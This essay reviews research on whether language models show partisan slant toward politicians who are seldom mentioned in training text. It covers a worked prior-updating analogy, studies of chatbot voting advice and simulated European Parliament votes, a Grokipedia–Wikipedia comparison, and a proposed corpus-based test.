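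A small party can also gain visibility by publishing a lot of accessible text. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models with web search during a Japanese election. The models recommended the Communist Party for profiles with left-leaning positions, although other parties held the same positions. The researchers attribute this to the party's open website and newspaper, since major Japanese news outlets block AI crawlers. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the party's pages from the search results. When the profiles contained no policy positions, the models recommended Sanseito and Team Mirai less often than the two parties' strong election results would suggest.

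### How scarcity could produce slant

Suppose someone knows only a politician's party and expects 60% of what they read about its members to be positive. Give that expectation the weight of ten mentions, then update it as real mentions arrive:

estimate = (10 × 0.6 + positive mentions) / (10 + all mentions).

Suppose two politicians from the party each get 20% positive coverage. For the one with 5 mentions, 1 of them positive, the estimate is 7/15, or 47%. For the one with 500 mentions, 100 of them positive, it is 106/510, or 21%. The party's good reputation raises the estimate much more for the politician who is seldom mentioned.

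The table adds a second party with a worse reputation, at 30% positive. Politicians from both parties receive identical coverage.

| Mentions | Positive mentions | Estimate, party at 60% | Estimate, party at 30% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 47% | 27% | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 27% | 22% | 5 |
| 500 | 100 | 21% | 20% | 0.6 |

Obscure politicians can therefore face a partisan gap even if nobody has written anything slanted about them. Having few mentions also makes an estimate easier to manipulate. Ten more hostile mentions would lower the estimate for the first party's politician with 5 mentions from 47% to 28%, but would lower the estimate for the one with 500 by less than half a point. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes a real version of this risk, in which hostile actors influence chatbots by targeting topics with little authoritative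 information.

This calculation is only an analogy. A language model doesn't count good and bad mentions, and the weight of ten is invented. The analogy also assumes that the model can link the politician to a party. If it can't, and the prompt doesn't name the party, the party's reputation can't affect the output. This may be why most of the gap between political camps disappeared when Elbouanani and colleagues used invented names. The gap could be widest for politicians whom a model can link to a party but about whom it has learned little else.

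### Simulated members of the European Parliament

Information in the prompt can partly make up for what a model never learned. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) asked four models to vote as each of 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. Many of these members are little known. LSE (2015) reports that newspaper coverage of members depends more on their profile in domestic politics than on their legislative work.

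Each prompt contained anonymised speeches about the proposal and either a short list of facts about the member, including name, country and party, or a summary of the member's Wikipedia article. The table gives the weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each kind of vote and is 1 for perfect predictions. Always predicting a vote in favour would score 0.666.

| Model | Facts, immediate answer | Wikipedia, immediate answer | Facts, reasoning first | Wikipedia, reasoning first |
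|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.773 | 0.760 | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.724 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.688 | 0.712 | 0.670 | 0.697 |

The longer description improved the small models' predictions in three of four comparisons and slightly worsened the large models' in all four. Small models probably contain less information about the members, so the added detail helps them more. The longer summary may have made it harder for the large models to pick out the member's national party, which was the best single predictor of a vote.

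Relying on party works well except when members vote against their own group. For the centre-left and progressive groups, the best model usually predicted the majority position, and most of its errors were on members who dissented. It did worst on groups at the edges of the political spectrum, and often got even the group's position wrong. Scarce text about those groups is one possible cause, but the model also predicted too many votes in favour, which would reduce accuracy most for groups that often vote against. Kreutner and colleagues did not sort members by how often training text mentions them, so the simulation can't separate these explanations.

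### The same politician in two encyclopedias

Additional text about a politician may differ from what already exists. In October 2025 Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, as an alternative to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of its articles with Wikipedia's by converting passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring how similar the lists were. Articles marked as adapted from Wikipedia had an average similarity of 0.90, but those on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament averaged below 0.8.

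Low similarity shows that the text differs but not whether it is slanted, so Triedman and Mantzarlis read two of the most dissimilar entries, on the British prime minister Keir Starmer and the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal. Grokipedia gave more prominence to alleged controversies in both. For example, its introduction to Jayapal mentions the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". Triedman and Mantzarlis describe the pattern as anecdotal, and because both politicians are left of centre, the comparison cannot show whether Grokipedia treats politicians on the right differently.

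The sourcing can also be circular. Grokipedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites a conversation in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. A developer who trained a model on that article would be training it partly on another chatbot's answer to a hostile request. For a well-known politician, thousands of other documents would dilute its effect. But Grokipedia began with articles that are popular on Wikipedia, so it probably adds little about the most obscure politicians.

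### A test of scarcity

There is little direct evidence that a shortage of training text about a politician causes political slant. Researchers have shown that models answer questions about rarely mentioned subjects less accurately, and auditors have found errors in models' answers about local candidates, but neither result shows that the errors favour one party. A better test would use a model with public training text, such as Olmo, and compare its answers about politicians from the same party and level of office who differ in how often that text mentions them.

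Mentions of these politicians are hard to count. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 10% of Olmo 2's main pretraining corpus and used software to link names, including variants, to Wikipedia articles. This method works for famous people but would miss councillors who have no article. The sample could also easily contain no mentions of someone who appears only five times in the corpus. Researchers would need to search the whole corpus for names from official candidate lists and separate people who share a name. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that linking mentions to the right entity gives more accurate counts than searching for matching text.

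For each politician, the researchers would then measure the error rate on questions with official answers, such as which office the person held and how they voted, counting refusals separately. They would also measure valence with a name-swap test, once with the party stated and once without. Because famous politicians may attract more criticism, they would need to rate the tone of each politician's mentions in the corpus as well. With one question per politician, they would need roughly 290 politicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 30% and 20%.

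If a model relies on party reputation when it has little text about a politician, politicians with few mentions should score close to their party's average, and those with many should score closer to the tone of their own coverage. Repeating the comparison in a second party would show whether the gap between parties narrows as mentions increase. Researchers could test the cause with Kandpal and colleagues' method, by removing most of the documents about some well-known politicians and retraining the model. Those politicians' scores should then move towards the party average.
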